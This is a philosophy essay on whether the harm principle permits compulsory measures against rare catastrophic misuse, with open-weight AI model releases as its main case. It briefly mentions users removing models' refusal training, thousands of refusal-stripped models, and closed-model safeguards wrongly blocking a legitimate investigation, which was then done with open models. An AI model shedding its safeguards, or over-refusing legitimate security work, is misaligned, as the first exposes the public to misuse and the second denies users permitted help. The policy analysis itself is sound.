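# Can rare but catastrophic harm justify compulsory safety measures? The harm principle, low base rates and open-weight AI models

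## The argument that low risk to others rules out compulsion

In political philosophy, the harm principle limits when a society may force people to act, or to stop acting, against their will. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that the only rightful purpose of such force against competent adults is "to prevent harm to others". A person's own good does not justify it. Other people may reason or plead with him, but they may not compel him or punish him for refusing. Mill applied the principle to public opinion as well as law, because he thought public opinion could coerce people as thoroughly as a court can.

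Critics of safety rules often appeal to the harm principle. They accept that the state may stop people from harming one another, but argue that it may not impose a rule when hardly anyone subject to it would harm anybody. This argument from low risk has obvious appeal in ordinary cases, but it is much harder to assess when the harm is a catastrophe that only a handful of people would ever cause.

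A compulsory measure, or mandate, is a safety requirement that is backed by law or a penalty and applies whether or not the person bound by it agrees. This definition is narrower than Mill's "compulsion and control" because it excludes social pressure. *The Ethical Significance of Post-Vaccination COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics* (Kraaijeveld, 2022) adopts a similar definition of coercion, under which a coerced person has no reasonable or acceptable alternative to doing what she would otherwise not do. A licence that a company needs in order to trade is compulsory in this sense, but a code of practice that it may ignore is not.

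### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Society may compel people only in order to prevent harm to others.
2. The prospect of harm to others justifies compulsion only if the risk is high enough.
3. Nearly everyone whom this measure binds poses a very low risk to others.
4. So the measure is unjustified.

Premise 1 is the harm principle, taken as a constraint. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, argues that philosophers use the name for several different principles, and he classes Mill's as a necessary condition: coercion is wrong unless its purpose is to prevent harm, and may be wrong even then. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a looser principle, that the need to prevent harm to others is always a relevant reason for a criminal prohibition. Edwards notes that Feinberg also accepted the prevention of serious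 offence as a relevant reason. A follower of Feinberg can therefore reject premise 1 as it stands. This helps a legislator very little here, because nobody defends measures against mass killing as a way to prevent offence.

Edwards also draws a more important distinction, between harm principles about the conduct (is it harmful?) and harm principles about the law (would forbidding the conduct prevent harm?). His example is the English offence of battery, which covers all unwanted touching outside the ordinary expectations of the time and place. Many such touches are harmless, so a principle that allows the law to forbid only harmful acts does not support the offence, but a principle about prevention may well support it if people who felt free to touch strangers harmlessly would sometimes misjudge and harm someone. The argument from low risk comes most naturally to someone thinking about the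 conduct, because it starts from what the people under the rule are themselves likely to do.

A harm principle has to account for risk, as premise 2 does. A review of Cohen's *Toleration and Freedom from Harm* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that if governments may forbid only acts that actually reduce someone's well-being, they cannot forbid a reckless act that happens to injure nobody, however grave the danger was. Mill avoids this problem by writing of "damage, or probability of damage", and *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* takes him to permit interference where there is only a risk. Later writers also include risk in the principle, but they differ on how much is required. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, has the state interfere only with choices that "harm or risk harming others", which sets no minimum. Leitzel (2005), in *From Harm to Robustness*,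 requires a "significant" risk. Feinberg requires an "unreasonable" one, which presumably depends on the activity's benefits as well as its danger. None of these wordings includes a number, so the harm principle alone does not determine what risk is "high enough" in premise 2.

There is still a good case for having some threshold. Almost anything a person does adds a little to the chance that somebody gets hurt. In discussing the sale of poisons in *On Liberty*, Mill conceded that nearly any legitimate freedom could fairly be described as making some crime easier. If every such increase in risk justified compulsion, the harm principle would protect nothing. Compulsion also does harm of its own, and that harm is certain. Essential Scholars' *Mill's Harm Principle* (2023) contrasts a potentially harmful act with an actually harmful prohibition, which restricts everyone's choice from the day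 it takes effect. Edwards gives a longer list of harms for the criminal law: punishment damages prisoners and their families, accusations spoil the lives of people who are never convicted, and cautious people give up lawful activities that are too close to the forbidden one. Lawmakers have little control over who suffers these harms. Under what Edwards calls the clumsiness argument, they may use a tool that does this much unpredictable damage only if it prevents harm in return.

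Premise 3 is a factual claim about a base rate, which is how often an event occurs in a group. If one driver in a thousand causes a serious crash each year, that is the base rate for drivers, and it applies to a particular driver only while nothing else is known about her, such as whether she drinks. Low base rates are common among activities that governments regulate. Drinking alcohol and possessing firearms are harmless in most instances but harmful overall, a problem Feinberg called "aggregative harms". Allowing everyone to do them increases the total harm, while banning them outright also prevents a great many harmless and even beneficial acts. Licensing is a middle course, but Feinberg thought that it "often has severe difficulties of its own".

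Premises 1 to 3 show, at most, that compulsion is unjustified against nearly everyone the measure binds. To conclude that the measure itself is unjustified, the critic must also assume that a rule is unjustified if it wrongs most of the people it binds, even if it rightly binds the rest. A legislator can sometimes avoid wronging harmless people by exempting them, but if nobody can identify them beforehand, the rule has to bind everyone or no one.

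Actual uses of the argument tend to be more careful than the four-line version. Kraaijeveld, for example, argued that Covid-19 vaccines reduced transmission too little and too briefly for the harm principle to directly justify coercive vaccination. He left open whether other principles might support a mandate.

### Why published model weights raise the question

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that its developer adjusts during training and that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, found people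 using Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development, it banned the accounts and reported them. The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to ban, because people run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do. They can also remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

Almost all of these people are harmless and choose open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* adds that such models let universities, small laboratories and countries build without depending on a foreign supplier. A few users may be harmful, but it is difficult for outsiders to tell which ones. CBS News searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, using a term for models with their refusals removed, and found more than 8,000. That number is weak evidence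 of intent, because refusals also obstruct honest work. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's own servers in 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the company's investigation as an attack, so its staff used open-weight models instead.

Manufacturers can recall most dangerous products, such as faulty cars, but nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Once a developer has published them, copies sit on machines all over the world. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that the developer has lost control of them. Even the Hindustan Times editorial, which opposes closing off open-weight AI, concedes that developers cannot recall the weights or add guardrails later. The police can still pursue a person who misuses a model, but any rule about the release itself has to operate beforehand, when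 the future users are unidentified and nearly all of them are harmless, as premise 3 describes.

A rule against releasing certain models would bind a few developers, perhaps none of whom intend any harm, but it would also burden everyone who would have downloaded the models. A critic can make the argument from low risk on behalf of either group, so it is useful to ask which one they mean.

Legislators and companies are arguing over such rules now. In July 2026 a large group of companies (more than 70 by CBS News's count, nearly 150 by the Hindustan Times') published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models also strengthen defenders. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected a ban but favoured mandatory safety testing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179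 Part 2*, thinks that no law can both guarantee everyone the freedom to publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks. In the autumn, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argued that any licensing regime for weights should include free-speech protections, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asked what a ban would look like and whether a government could carry it out. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) had already argued that some proposals would impose heavy compliance costs on open developers, and that policymakers should pursue them only with sufficient justification. It also called for more research on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do.

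### Three readings of "the risk is low"

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "risk" measures. Suppose, for example, that ten million people own a certain tool, and that each year one of them uses it to kill 1,000 people. The others never hurt anyone with it, and no one can tell in advance who the killer will be.

On one reading, the risk is the *probability* that a given holder does harm, which here is 1 in 10 million a year. This base rate does not account for how many people die when the harm occurs.

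A second reading combines probability with severity. Placani, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of risk, treats risk of harm in roughly this way, and the usual way to put it into one figure is expected harm: multiply the probability of each possible outcome by the size of its harm, and add up the results. A holder in the example has two possible outcomes, killing 1,000 people or killing nobody, so the expected harm per holder is

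(1 ÷ 10,000,000) × 1,000 = 0.0001 deaths a year.

No actual holder causes 0.0001 deaths. The figure is an average over a great many people who cause none and one who causes 1,000.

The third reading adds up the expected harm of everyone who holds the tool:

10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 deaths a year.

All three figures are correct and follow from the same facts, but one can change while the other two stay the same. If each holder instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a single person, the probability per holder would be a thousand times higher, but the expected deaths per holder and the expected total would not change. If the original tool had only 10,000 holders with the same rate of misuse, the expected total would fall from 1,000 deaths a year to one, but both figures per holder would stay the same.

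A critic who says that nearly every holder poses a very low risk is right about both the probability of killing and the expected deaths per holder. A supporter of a compulsory measure who says that the tool poses a high risk is also right, since 1,000 people die every year. These claims are compatible, but either side can go wrong by changing what "risk" means partway through the argument. The critic does this by moving from "each holder is very unlikely to kill" to "there is very little killing for a law to prevent". The supporter does the opposite by treating the yearly total as a fact about each holder, as though ten million people were dangerous.

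The argument is valid only if "risk" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Premise 3 is true of each holder individually, so premise 2 must also be about individuals. It must say that compulsion is permissible only against someone who herself poses a high enough risk. That is a substantial moral claim, which the harm principle in Mill's sentence neither includes nor excludes.

### Some justification, and enough

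The conclusion can also cause confusion, because "this measure is justified" can mean either that there is some reason for the measure or that it is the right thing to do once everything has been considered. Philosophers call the second sense "justified all things considered".

Mill held that only harm, or the probability of it, can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. His examples come from competition. Whoever wins a place in an overcrowded profession, or does best in a competitive examination, gains from other people's loss. Society still leaves the winners alone unless they used force or fraud, because it judges that people do better on the whole when they can compete freely. Edwards adds conditions that do not involve weighing harms. A coercive law must be clear and public, must not apply to the past, and must respect basic rights. For public health, Kraaijeveld also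 asks whether the measure is the only way to achieve the result, or plainly the most effective one, and whether the benefit outweighs the social damage.

In the example of the tool, a thousand deaths a year are a reason to do something, if the law may count the total at all, but they do not settle whether the state should confiscate ten million tools. Confiscation might save 900 lives or, if the killers easily find another weapon, almost none. Registering the owners might save nearly as many lives as confiscation at a fraction of the cost. The argument "it would prevent deaths, therefore we must do it" ignores how many deaths a measure would prevent and whether a cheaper one would do nearly as well.

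The argument from low risk has the same two meanings. In its strong form, low risk means the measure has no justification at all, so nobody needs to look at costs or alternatives. In its weak form, the measure has some justification, but the low risk makes it too slight to outweigh the burden on harmless people, and showing this requires figures. A critic who asserts the strong form but defends only the weak one when challenged has given up the claim that low risk rules out compulsion in principle.

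Anyone judging a compulsory measure against a rare catastrophe therefore has to answer the following questions, in this order:

1. Does the harm principle allow society to compel people when the harm would come about through somebody else's misuse?
2. Must the risk be high enough for each person whom the measure binds, or for all of them together?
3. How likely is the catastrophe, given that hardly anything like it has ever happened?
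4. How much weight should a small chance of a very large loss carry against costs that are certain?
5. How many harmless people, purchases or models would the measure catch, and would something less restrictive do nearly as well?
6. Where the measure concerns an open-weight model, how much does the release add to what a misuser could already do?
7. Which compulsory measure, if any, do the answers support?

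## Deciding whether the harm principle covers misuse by other people

### Mill on the sale of poisons

Mill took up a case of this kind in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. Selling arsenic does not in itself harm anyone. Harm follows only if a customer poisons somebody, and most customers want the arsenic for an ordinary purpose, such as killing rats. Mill asked how far the law may restrict the sale to stop the few who intend murder.

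Mill thought the state could rightly ban the manufacture and sale of poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also need it for innocent and even useful purposes, and the state cannot keep it from murderers without keeping it from everybody else. He also rejected the milder rule of always requiring a doctor's certificate, because this would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses.

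Mill accepted two other measures. The law may make the seller label the drug as dangerous, because no buyer can want to remain unaware that it is poisonous. It may also make the seller keep a register of the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the purpose the buyer gives. If the buyer has no prescription, it may require a witness. Mill borrowed Jeremy Bentham's term for this, "preappointed evidence", which means a record the law requires at the time of a transaction in case of trouble later, such as the signatures on a contract. A register makes a poisoner much easier to catch while barely hindering honest buyers.

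The register burdens every buyer, and Mill assumed that most buyers were harmless, so he did not think that low risk rules out compulsion. He objected to the certificate because it burdened honest buyers too much. He came closer to the critic's side on beer houses, where he objected to limiting their number partly because this inconvenienced everyone on account of the few who would abuse them. But by abuse he mostly meant drunkenness, which he considered the drinker's own affair. When drink led to violence, he preferred to restrict the individual. The law could penalise a man for getting drunk if a court had already convicted him of violence while drunk, but this approach works only for people who have already shown themselves to be dangerous.

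Mill also thought governments were more likely to abuse the power to prevent crime than the power to punish it, because nearly any freedom can be described as making some crime easier. A prosecutor has to show that a particular person committed a particular crime, but an official who wants to restrict a freedom to prevent crime only has to show that the freedom might help somebody commit one.

It is less clear what Mill would have said about a poison that could kill a city. A register deters murderers through the fear of getting caught, so it does little to stop one who expects to die in the attack, and it does nothing for the victims of a first offence. A society may reasonably rely on catching a poisoner afterwards when he kills one or two people. Relying on this is much less reasonable when he kills thousands, so the case for requiring a certificate is stronger. Mill allowed interference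 on the mere probability of damage, but he did not explain how the size of the damage should affect whether interference is justified.

### Harmful conduct and harm prevention

Mill's statement of the harm principle contains an ambiguity that later writers inherited. He first says that coercion must aim to prevent harm, then adds a little later that the conduct itself must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else". A ban on selling arsenic could meet the first condition and fail the second, because most sales harm no one. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, separate the two ideas into principles that each give the state a reason, though not a conclusive one, to criminalise conduct. Their Harmful Conduct Principle applies to a type of conduct that wrongfully causes harm or creates a danger of harm. Their Harm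 Prevention Principle applies when criminalising the conduct would efficiently prevent harm.

The Harmful Conduct Principle does cover some conduct that happens to hurt nobody. Someone who drives round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road has driven dangerously even if the road turns out to be empty, because he took a chance on there being another car. The principle runs into difficulty with drink-driving, which English law defines in two ways. One offence is driving while unfit through drink, and this fits the principle easily. The other is driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the body, which catches three sorts of driver:

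- drivers whom the alcohol has impaired;
- drivers whom it has not impaired, but who do not know this and so take a chance with other people's safety;
- drivers whom it has not impaired and who know it, perhaps because they have taken tests.

A driver who is over the alcohol limit but knows that she is safe neither creates nor takes an unreasonable risk, so the Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to convict her. A legislature could treat exceeding the limit as evidence of unfitness, but the principle would require it to let her prove that she was fit. The Harm Prevention Principle can justify a strict limit if it prevents more harm, relative to the burdens it imposes, than a law that requires prosecutors to prove impairment.

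Gun licences raise the same problem, except that the harm also depends on another person's choice. Suppose someone leaves a gun and ammunition in a car, and a thief takes them and shoots somebody. Duff and Marshall find it plausible that citizens have some duty to consider how their conduct may help others to do harm. But people disagree about how far this duty goes, and a law that only required reasonable care would give them little guidance. A sensible legislator therefore writes detailed rules about who may own a gun and how they must store it. An unlicensed owner breaks these rules even if she is as careful as any licence holder, and only the Harm Prevention Principle gives a reason for applying them to her.

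Regulation is easier to justify in both examples than it is for catastrophic misuse. Many drivers over the limit, for instance, are dangerous. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak would allow such an offence only if more than half of those who commit it cause harm or create an unjustified risk, a condition that Duff and Marshall do not insist on. A rule against owning something that one person in ten million would use for mass murder falls far short of Husak's condition.

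Edwards distinguishes harm principles that state a necessary condition from those that do not. He also asks whether preventing harm is a positive reason for a law or only removes an objection to it. He reads Mill's principle in the second way, because a lawmaker's good purpose cannot by itself create a reason for a law. The most important difference between harm principles here is what each is used to test.

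| Type of principle | What it requires of an offence | Who holds it | What follows if each person poses little risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-centred | The forbidden conduct is harmful, or creates an unjustified risk | Simester and von Hirsch, in some passages | The offence usually fails |
| Instrumental | Forbidding the conduct would probably prevent harm | Feinberg; Simester and von Hirsch, officially | Nothing, until someone estimates the effect of the law |
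| Purposive | The lawmaker's aim is to prevent harm, or to forbid what is harmful | Mill; Husak, who also allows the aim of forbidding evil | Nothing |

The legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch wrote *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011). A lawmaker can sincerely aim to prevent harm without preventing any, so the purposive test is far too easy to pass on its own.

The choice between the other two principles depends on why anyone should accept a harm principle. Edwards sketches one argument that the state may coerce a person only if her disobedience would give somebody else a grievance, and nobody has a grievance against a person who neither harms nor endangers them. That argument supports an act-centred principle. The clumsiness argument says that the law does so much collateral damage that only preventing harm can justify it, which supports an instrumental principle. A critic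 who argues from low risk is therefore relying on something like the grievance argument, and should be ready to defend it.

### When breaking an over-inclusive rule is wrong

Punishing a harmless person for breaking a strict rule may seem unfair, even if the rule prevents harm. Duff and Marshall reply that the state should justify such a rule in two stages, first as a regulation and only then as a criminal offence.

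They begin with a state that merely urges people to drive safely. Some drivers will ignore the advice, and conscientious ones will not know how fast is too fast. More detailed guidelines would help conscientious drivers, but drivers tend to overrate their own skill and would make exceptions for themselves. So the state has good reason to set binding limits, even though it knows some experts could safely exceed them. It cannot simply exempt anyone who can exceed them safely, because overconfident drivers would think the exemption applied to them. It could exempt drivers who pass an advanced test, but somebody would have to pay for the tests, the rich might buy their way out of the rules, and a safe driver who had not taken the test would still be breaking the law.

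The state therefore has to admit to the expert that she doesn't need the limit to drive safely, and that it must enforce the limit on everyone to make other people drive safely. Duff and Marshall think that she ought to accept this if the rule is well designed to prevent a harm that is properly the state's concern, and if the burden on her is reasonable. She then owes it to her fellow citizens to obey, and wrongs them if she doesn't. A court that convicts her is convicting her of breaking a fair rule, and it should not sentence her as though she had been dangerous. Her duty to obey does not extend to regulations that are corrupt or badly made.

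Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, a review of Simester and von Hirsch's book, doubts that this kind of reasoning can justify punishment. On her view, a driver who runs a red light at noon with nobody in sight does nothing wrong. One argument for holding even the racing driver Mario Andretti to 55 miles an hour is that no workable law could stop bad drivers and exempt him. She replies that a lower standard of proof would also convict more guilty people, yet we reject it because it would convict more innocent people too. Even if the legislature can't write the exception in advance, a court might still recognise that a particular driver was safe. And if his real fault is selfishness, or weakening respect for the rules, that is a different wrong from the one the speed limit was meant to prevent, and may deserve a different punishment.

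Duff and Marshall can partly answer this, since they would convict the expert only of the breach. They have more difficulty explaining why a court should still censure a defendant it knows was harmless. But Ferzan's objection is to punishment, and she accepts that an over-inclusive rule may be the best a legislature can do. Her objection gives a regulator reason to prefer mild penalties and to let courts consider a defendant's harmlessness, but it does not show that the rule should never have existed.

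### When somebody else chooses to do the harm

A harm is remote when conduct leads to it only if something else also happens. Duff and Marshall explain that von Hirsch distinguishes three kinds. In *abstract endangerment*, the conduct is usually dangerous but may not be in a given case, as with driving over the alcohol limit. *Accumulative harm* occurs only when many people do the same thing. A whole town's rubbish may make a river a threat to health, for example, though one household's will not. With an *intervening choice*, the harm depends on what another person decides to do, as when a thief fires a stolen gun. Catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model is of this third kind, because once the developer has published the weights, an attack happens only if someone else decides to carry it out.

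When harm depends on another person's later choice, there is a problem of fair imputation, which is whether the law can fairly hold the first person responsible for what the second chose to do. Ferzan reports that Simester and von Hirsch think a high probability of harm is not enough to justify this, because people have a right to be treated as separate agents who answer for their own actions. The first person must also have some "normative involvement" in the second person's crime. Urging or helping someone to commit a crime counts as involvement, but merely doing something that others may copy does not. For products, Simester and von Hirsch propose looking at the core function. They think that supplying a military flamethrower expresses support for its use because, unlike a car, it has no legitimate uses. In borderline cases, they think the law should also require that the supplier intended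 a criminal use.

By this test, a general-purpose AI model is much more like a car than a flamethrower. That would hardly be true of a model trained specifically to plan poisonings. Mill made nearly the same distinction when he wrote about a poison with no use except murder.

*The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* defends a similar limit against the "broken windows" theory of policing, which holds that minor disorder leads to serious crime. The theory would let the state punish a beggar for sitting quietly on the pavement, because his presence signals to criminals that nobody polices the area and so makes robbery more likely. The paper objects that this unfairly punishes him for effects he never intended. He would share responsibility for a robbery only if he had knowingly assisted it, intentionally encouraged it or underwritten it. But the paper allows the state to override this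 requirement of fairness when that is necessary to prevent extraordinarily grave harm. Street crime is not that grave, but a catastrophe that killed thousands surely would be. The state would still have to show that the unfair measure was necessary to prevent it.

It is unclear whether a developer "knowingly assists" an attack if it knows only that somebody among millions of users may attempt one. The criminal law mostly avoids such questions because, as Ferzan points out, it requires an accomplice to act with the purpose of helping. A prisoner who hands another inmate a knife may therefore escape liability even if he knows how it will be used. Legislators are much less cautious when they create new offences. For example, a law on gun ownership may restrict a trained owner who lives alone because somebody might steal the gun. Ferzan thinks that Simester and von Hirsch take too narrow a view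 of when people are responsible for what others do.

Criminal lawyers also object to punishing a user for an early step towards a possible crime. In a passage that Ferzan quotes, Andrew Ashworth argues that an overt act done with a criminal intention should not be enough to convict someone of an attempt, because the person might still change their mind and because allowing conviction at such an early stage would give the police considerable power over individuals. An offence of merely possessing a dangerous object is even harder to defend, because the prosecutor need not prove any criminal intention. A duty to keep the object secure is easier to defend, since an owner who neglects it has already done something wrong.

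Ashworth has also argued, with Lucia Zedner, that the state treats a person merely as a means to other people's ends if it censures and punishes her to prevent harm that might otherwise occur. Edwards answers with an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A traveller uses a ticket-seller as a means of getting a ticket, but does not treat him as a *mere* means so long as he respects him as a person with projects of his own. Similarly, lawmakers who aim to prevent harm can still refuse to punish anyone who has not done wrong and does not deserve it. This is a good answer, but a harmless person who breaks an over-inclusive rule does wrong only if the rule was fair to her. If its burden on her was unreasonable, she has done no wrong, and Edwards's answer does not justify punishing her.

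Edwards also points out that imputation is a problem only for act-centred harm principles. A law satisfies an instrumental principle if it would prevent harm, however many people's choices lie between the forbidden conduct and the injury. He therefore treats the demand for fair imputation as part of a separate principle, that the state may criminalise only what is morally wrong.

### How grave, how likely and how useful

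Feinberg's rule in *Harm to Others* (1984) is that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify prohibiting the conduct that might cause it. The rule also allows more risk when the conduct is more valuable to the person and to others. Under the ordinary test that Ferzan finds in Simester and von Hirsch, one likewise weighs the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the social value of the conduct and the loss of choice, and then checks that the law respects limits such as privacy and free expression.

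Feinberg's rule sets no fixed probability of harm below which conduct is automatically safe from interference. This matters even on the act-centred reading, because a very small risk can be unjustified. Edwards discusses a trespasser who takes precautions before napping in a stranger's bed. The risk to the householder may be tiny, but it is unjustifiable if the trespasser has little or no reason to create it and the possible harm is great.

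The second half of the rule helps the critic. People have strong reasons to publish and use AI models, and a regulator cannot condemn a release merely by describing something terrible that somebody might do with the model. But the two halves together can also support a modest safety measure. A developer may have a strong reason to release a model but only a weak reason to skip a cheap test beforehand, so releasing it untested could be unreasonable even if releasing it after the test is not.

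The rule does not specify how to weigh a harm's severity against its probability. If the law may act against one harm, it is unclear whether it may also act against another that is a thousand times graver but a thousand times less likely. A regulator who multiplies probability by severity will say yes, but contractualists, who ask what each person could reasonably reject, may not. Simester and von Hirsch make a related complaint, that the ordinary test counts liberty as one consideration among several but does not specify how much weight it has.

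If small probabilities of harm count, the harm principle may seem to permit any law. Harcourt argued in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999) that it could already no longer exclude laws, because claims of harm had become so common that each side in a dispute could make one, and the principle does not explain how to compare them. Ferzan thinks that the shift towards preventive offences has since stretched it to breaking point. These objections have some force. Edwards admits that even a ban on picking daisies would probably prevent some harm, since a few people would avoid back injuries and allergic reactions. He replies that a full statement of the instrumental principle also rules out a law if there is a morally better way to prevent the harm, or if the law itself does disproportionate harm.

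That rules out the ban on daisies, but it also concedes a good deal to Harcourt, because most of the exclusions come from the added conditions. Almost any proposal about catastrophic misuse might prevent *some* harm, so a legislator learns little from knowing that one might. The principle is more useful when it requires evidence. Simester and von Hirsch require supporters of a new offence to show that it will help to prevent harm, and a frightening scenario is not evidence of that.

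### Users, producers and the argument from low risk

The argument from low risk is strongest against a criminal offence that binds users, when the harm principle is given an act-centred reading. It is stronger here than in the drink-driving case because a driver may honestly misjudge how drunk he is, but hardly anyone is mistaken about whether they are planning a massacre. Nearly all users of an open-weight model know that they will not misuse it in this way, so they are like the driver who knows that she is safe. A few might be careless, for example by passing a dangerous version to a stranger, but the law could deal with that conduct directly. On the instrumental and purposive readings, the strong form of the argument fails, because the law might still prevent some harm even if most users are harmless.

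A duty on the producer changes the facts as well as the legal form. Suppose that a single company sold all ten million tools in the earlier example, and that each owner independently has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing with one in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

The company creates a more than negligible risk by selling the tool, even though each owner poses only a negligible one. On an act-centred reading of the harm principle, the company can still argue that the killings are other people's choices. That defence depends on whether the killings can be imputed to the company, which the low risk posed by each owner does not settle.

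The defence is also weaker against a regulatory duty than against a criminal charge. Duff and Marshall point out that a regulation, unlike a criminal prohibition, does not declare the conduct wrong, so the state need not show that the conduct was wrong before it was regulated. A shopkeeper who fails to fill in Mill's register answers for that omission and is not accused of murder. Likewise, a developer that does not run a compulsory test answers for its own omission. Germany has a separate category of regulatory offences, *Ordnungswidrigkeiten*, which carry penalties without the full censure of the criminal law. If a legislature instead makes breach of the duty a crime, it must also show that the duty was fair enough for breaching it to be wrong.

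The harm principle still applies to a measure that is called "regulatory". Tomlin (2014), in *Retributivists! The Harm Principle Is Not for You!*, stresses that Mill's principle extends far beyond the criminal law. A developer that cannot lawfully release a model without a licence is under compulsion whether the penalty is prison or a fine.

Regulating producers still affects harmless users. In *On Liberty*, Mill calls trade a "social act", which makes sellers answerable to society. (A developer that gives its weights away may reply that it is publishing rather than trading.) He thought that most rules about how sellers operate, such as precautions to protect workers or prevent fraud, raise no question of individual liberty. But he made an exception for rules that make a product impossible or difficult to obtain, including restrictions on poisons, because they infringe the buyer's liberty.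 A test that delays a release by a few weeks has little effect on people who want to use the model, whereas a ban denies it to all of them. A critic can therefore still object to a duty on developers, but has to show how it would burden users.

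## Deciding whose risk counts: each person's or everyone's together

Philosophers have argued about small individual risks most fully in the debate over compulsory vaccination. A person who refuses a measles vaccine will probably infect nobody, but if enough people refuse, measles spreads and some of those who catch it die. Critics of compulsion can point to the low risk from each refuser and supporters to the outbreak, so legislators have to decide which of the two the law may act on.

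### Firing a gun into the air

Jessica Flanigan, in *A Defense of Compulsory Vaccination* (2014), compares refusing a vaccine to firing a gun into the air. Most of these bullets land harmlessly, but the shooter still has no right to risk the lives of people nearby, and the state may stop him before the bullet lands. Flanigan thinks the state may require vaccination for the same reason. Like the critic, she counts the risk that one person imposes on the people around him, but she claims that this risk is already too high.

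How well the comparison works depends on how many other people are immune. *Libertarianism and Collective Action* (2018) points out that in a community with herd immunity, where enough people are immune to stop the disease from spreading, one more unvaccinated person takes on a very small risk herself and poses none to anyone else. That is more like firing into the air over an empty desert. *The Implications of Libertarianism for Compulsory Vaccination* (Bernstein, 2017) adds that libertarians defend the right to own and use cars and firearms, which puts other people at much greater risk than going unvaccinated does.

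Flanigan could reply that driving is useful and random gunfire is not, so even a small risk from gunfire is unreasonable. But someone who refuses a vaccine usually thinks she has a reason, such as wanting to control what goes into her body. We can't tell from the analogy alone whether that reason is good enough.

### Taking part in a collective harm

In *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination*, Brennan (2016) tries to justify compulsory vaccination even if each person who refuses poses only a negligible risk to others. He addresses libertarians, who hold that the state may coerce individuals only to stop them from wrongly harming others, never simply for the public good. He thinks that if he can persuade them, the case for mandates must be very strong.

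Brennan imagines ten sharpshooters who are about to kill an innocent child. Their bullets will all arrive at the same moment, and any one of them would be fatal. You cannot save the child, and the sharpshooters invite you to join them. Your shot would make no difference to whether the child dies, but it still seems wrong to fire, and it seems permissible for somebody to stop you by force. Brennan explains this with a "clean hands principle", under which people have a duty, sometimes enforceable by others, not to take part in a collectively harmful activity, even if each person's contribution is negligible. On this principle, the state may require each person who refuses vaccines to be vaccinated, because those who refuse collectively impose a risk of disease.

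Brennan needs an exception for ordinary risks, because drivers also collectively endanger other people. He takes it from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that a person may be exposed to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Brennan says driving passes this test because everyone benefits from being allowed to drive. Planting a bomb with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding fails it, and he thinks refusing a vaccine does too.

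*Libertarianism and Collective Action* objects that the firing squad is the wrong example. Each bullet would kill the child on its own, so a libertarian can condemn each sharpshooter for their own shot, without any principle about groups. An unvaccinated person's conduct is usually neither necessary nor sufficient for anyone's illness. Suppose that A catches a disease and passes it to E, who passes it to J, who could not be vaccinated for medical reasons. If either A or E had been vaccinated, J would not have been infected by this route.

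The paper therefore gives a closer example, in which many unconnected people each send a small parcel of code to somebody's website for fun. One parcel does nothing, but past a certain number the website may break. If it would be wrong to send the parcel that crosses the threshold, a libertarian does seem to need the clean hands principle. But the principle then allows compulsion only when the group is imposing a risk or, according to the paper's conclusion, is approaching the point of imposing one, so compulsion has to end once vaccination has restored herd immunity.

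This limit is awkward even for vaccines, because a mandate that lapses whenever it succeeds may have to return a few years later. It suits catastrophic misuse much less well, because a single attacker may give no warning, whereas a health ministry gets some from falling vaccination rates.

Bernstein makes two further objections to Brennan. The first is that the definition of acceptable risk depends on whether people are better off for being exposed to the risk, and libertarians do not let the state restrict liberty to make people better off. The second is that if the state may forbid any negligible contribution to a serious collective risk, it may forbid people to buy fuel-inefficient cars, since the combined exhaust of such cars does serious environmental damage.

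These are good objections to calling Brennan's argument libertarian, but they weaken it much less for people who aren't libertarians. Most people already accept that the state may regulate exhaust fumes, even though no single car makes the air dangerous. Bernstein himself says that if a deep commitment to liberty means standing by while herd immunity collapses, we should give up the commitment. A legislator who is not a libertarian can therefore reasonably add people's risks together when each person contributes to the danger. She still has to ask how large each contribution is, because nearly everyone contributes to some collective harm.

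### How much a Covid-19 vaccine protected other people

Kraaijeveld's case against coercive Covid-19 vaccination depends on this question of size. He reports that vaccination cut transmission by about 40 to 50 per cent in households studied in January and February 2021. A later study of the Delta variant found almost no difference. The virus was caught by 25 per cent of the household contacts of infected vaccinated people and 23 per cent of the household contacts of infected unvaccinated people. He also cites an estimate that a government using vaccine passports would probably have to exclude at least 1,000 unvaccinated people to prevent one transmission.

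The household figures compare people who were already infected, which leaves out that a vaccine can also protect others by preventing the first infection. By 2022 this protection was partial and faded within months, so including it would probably strengthen the case for a mandate only for a short time after each dose.

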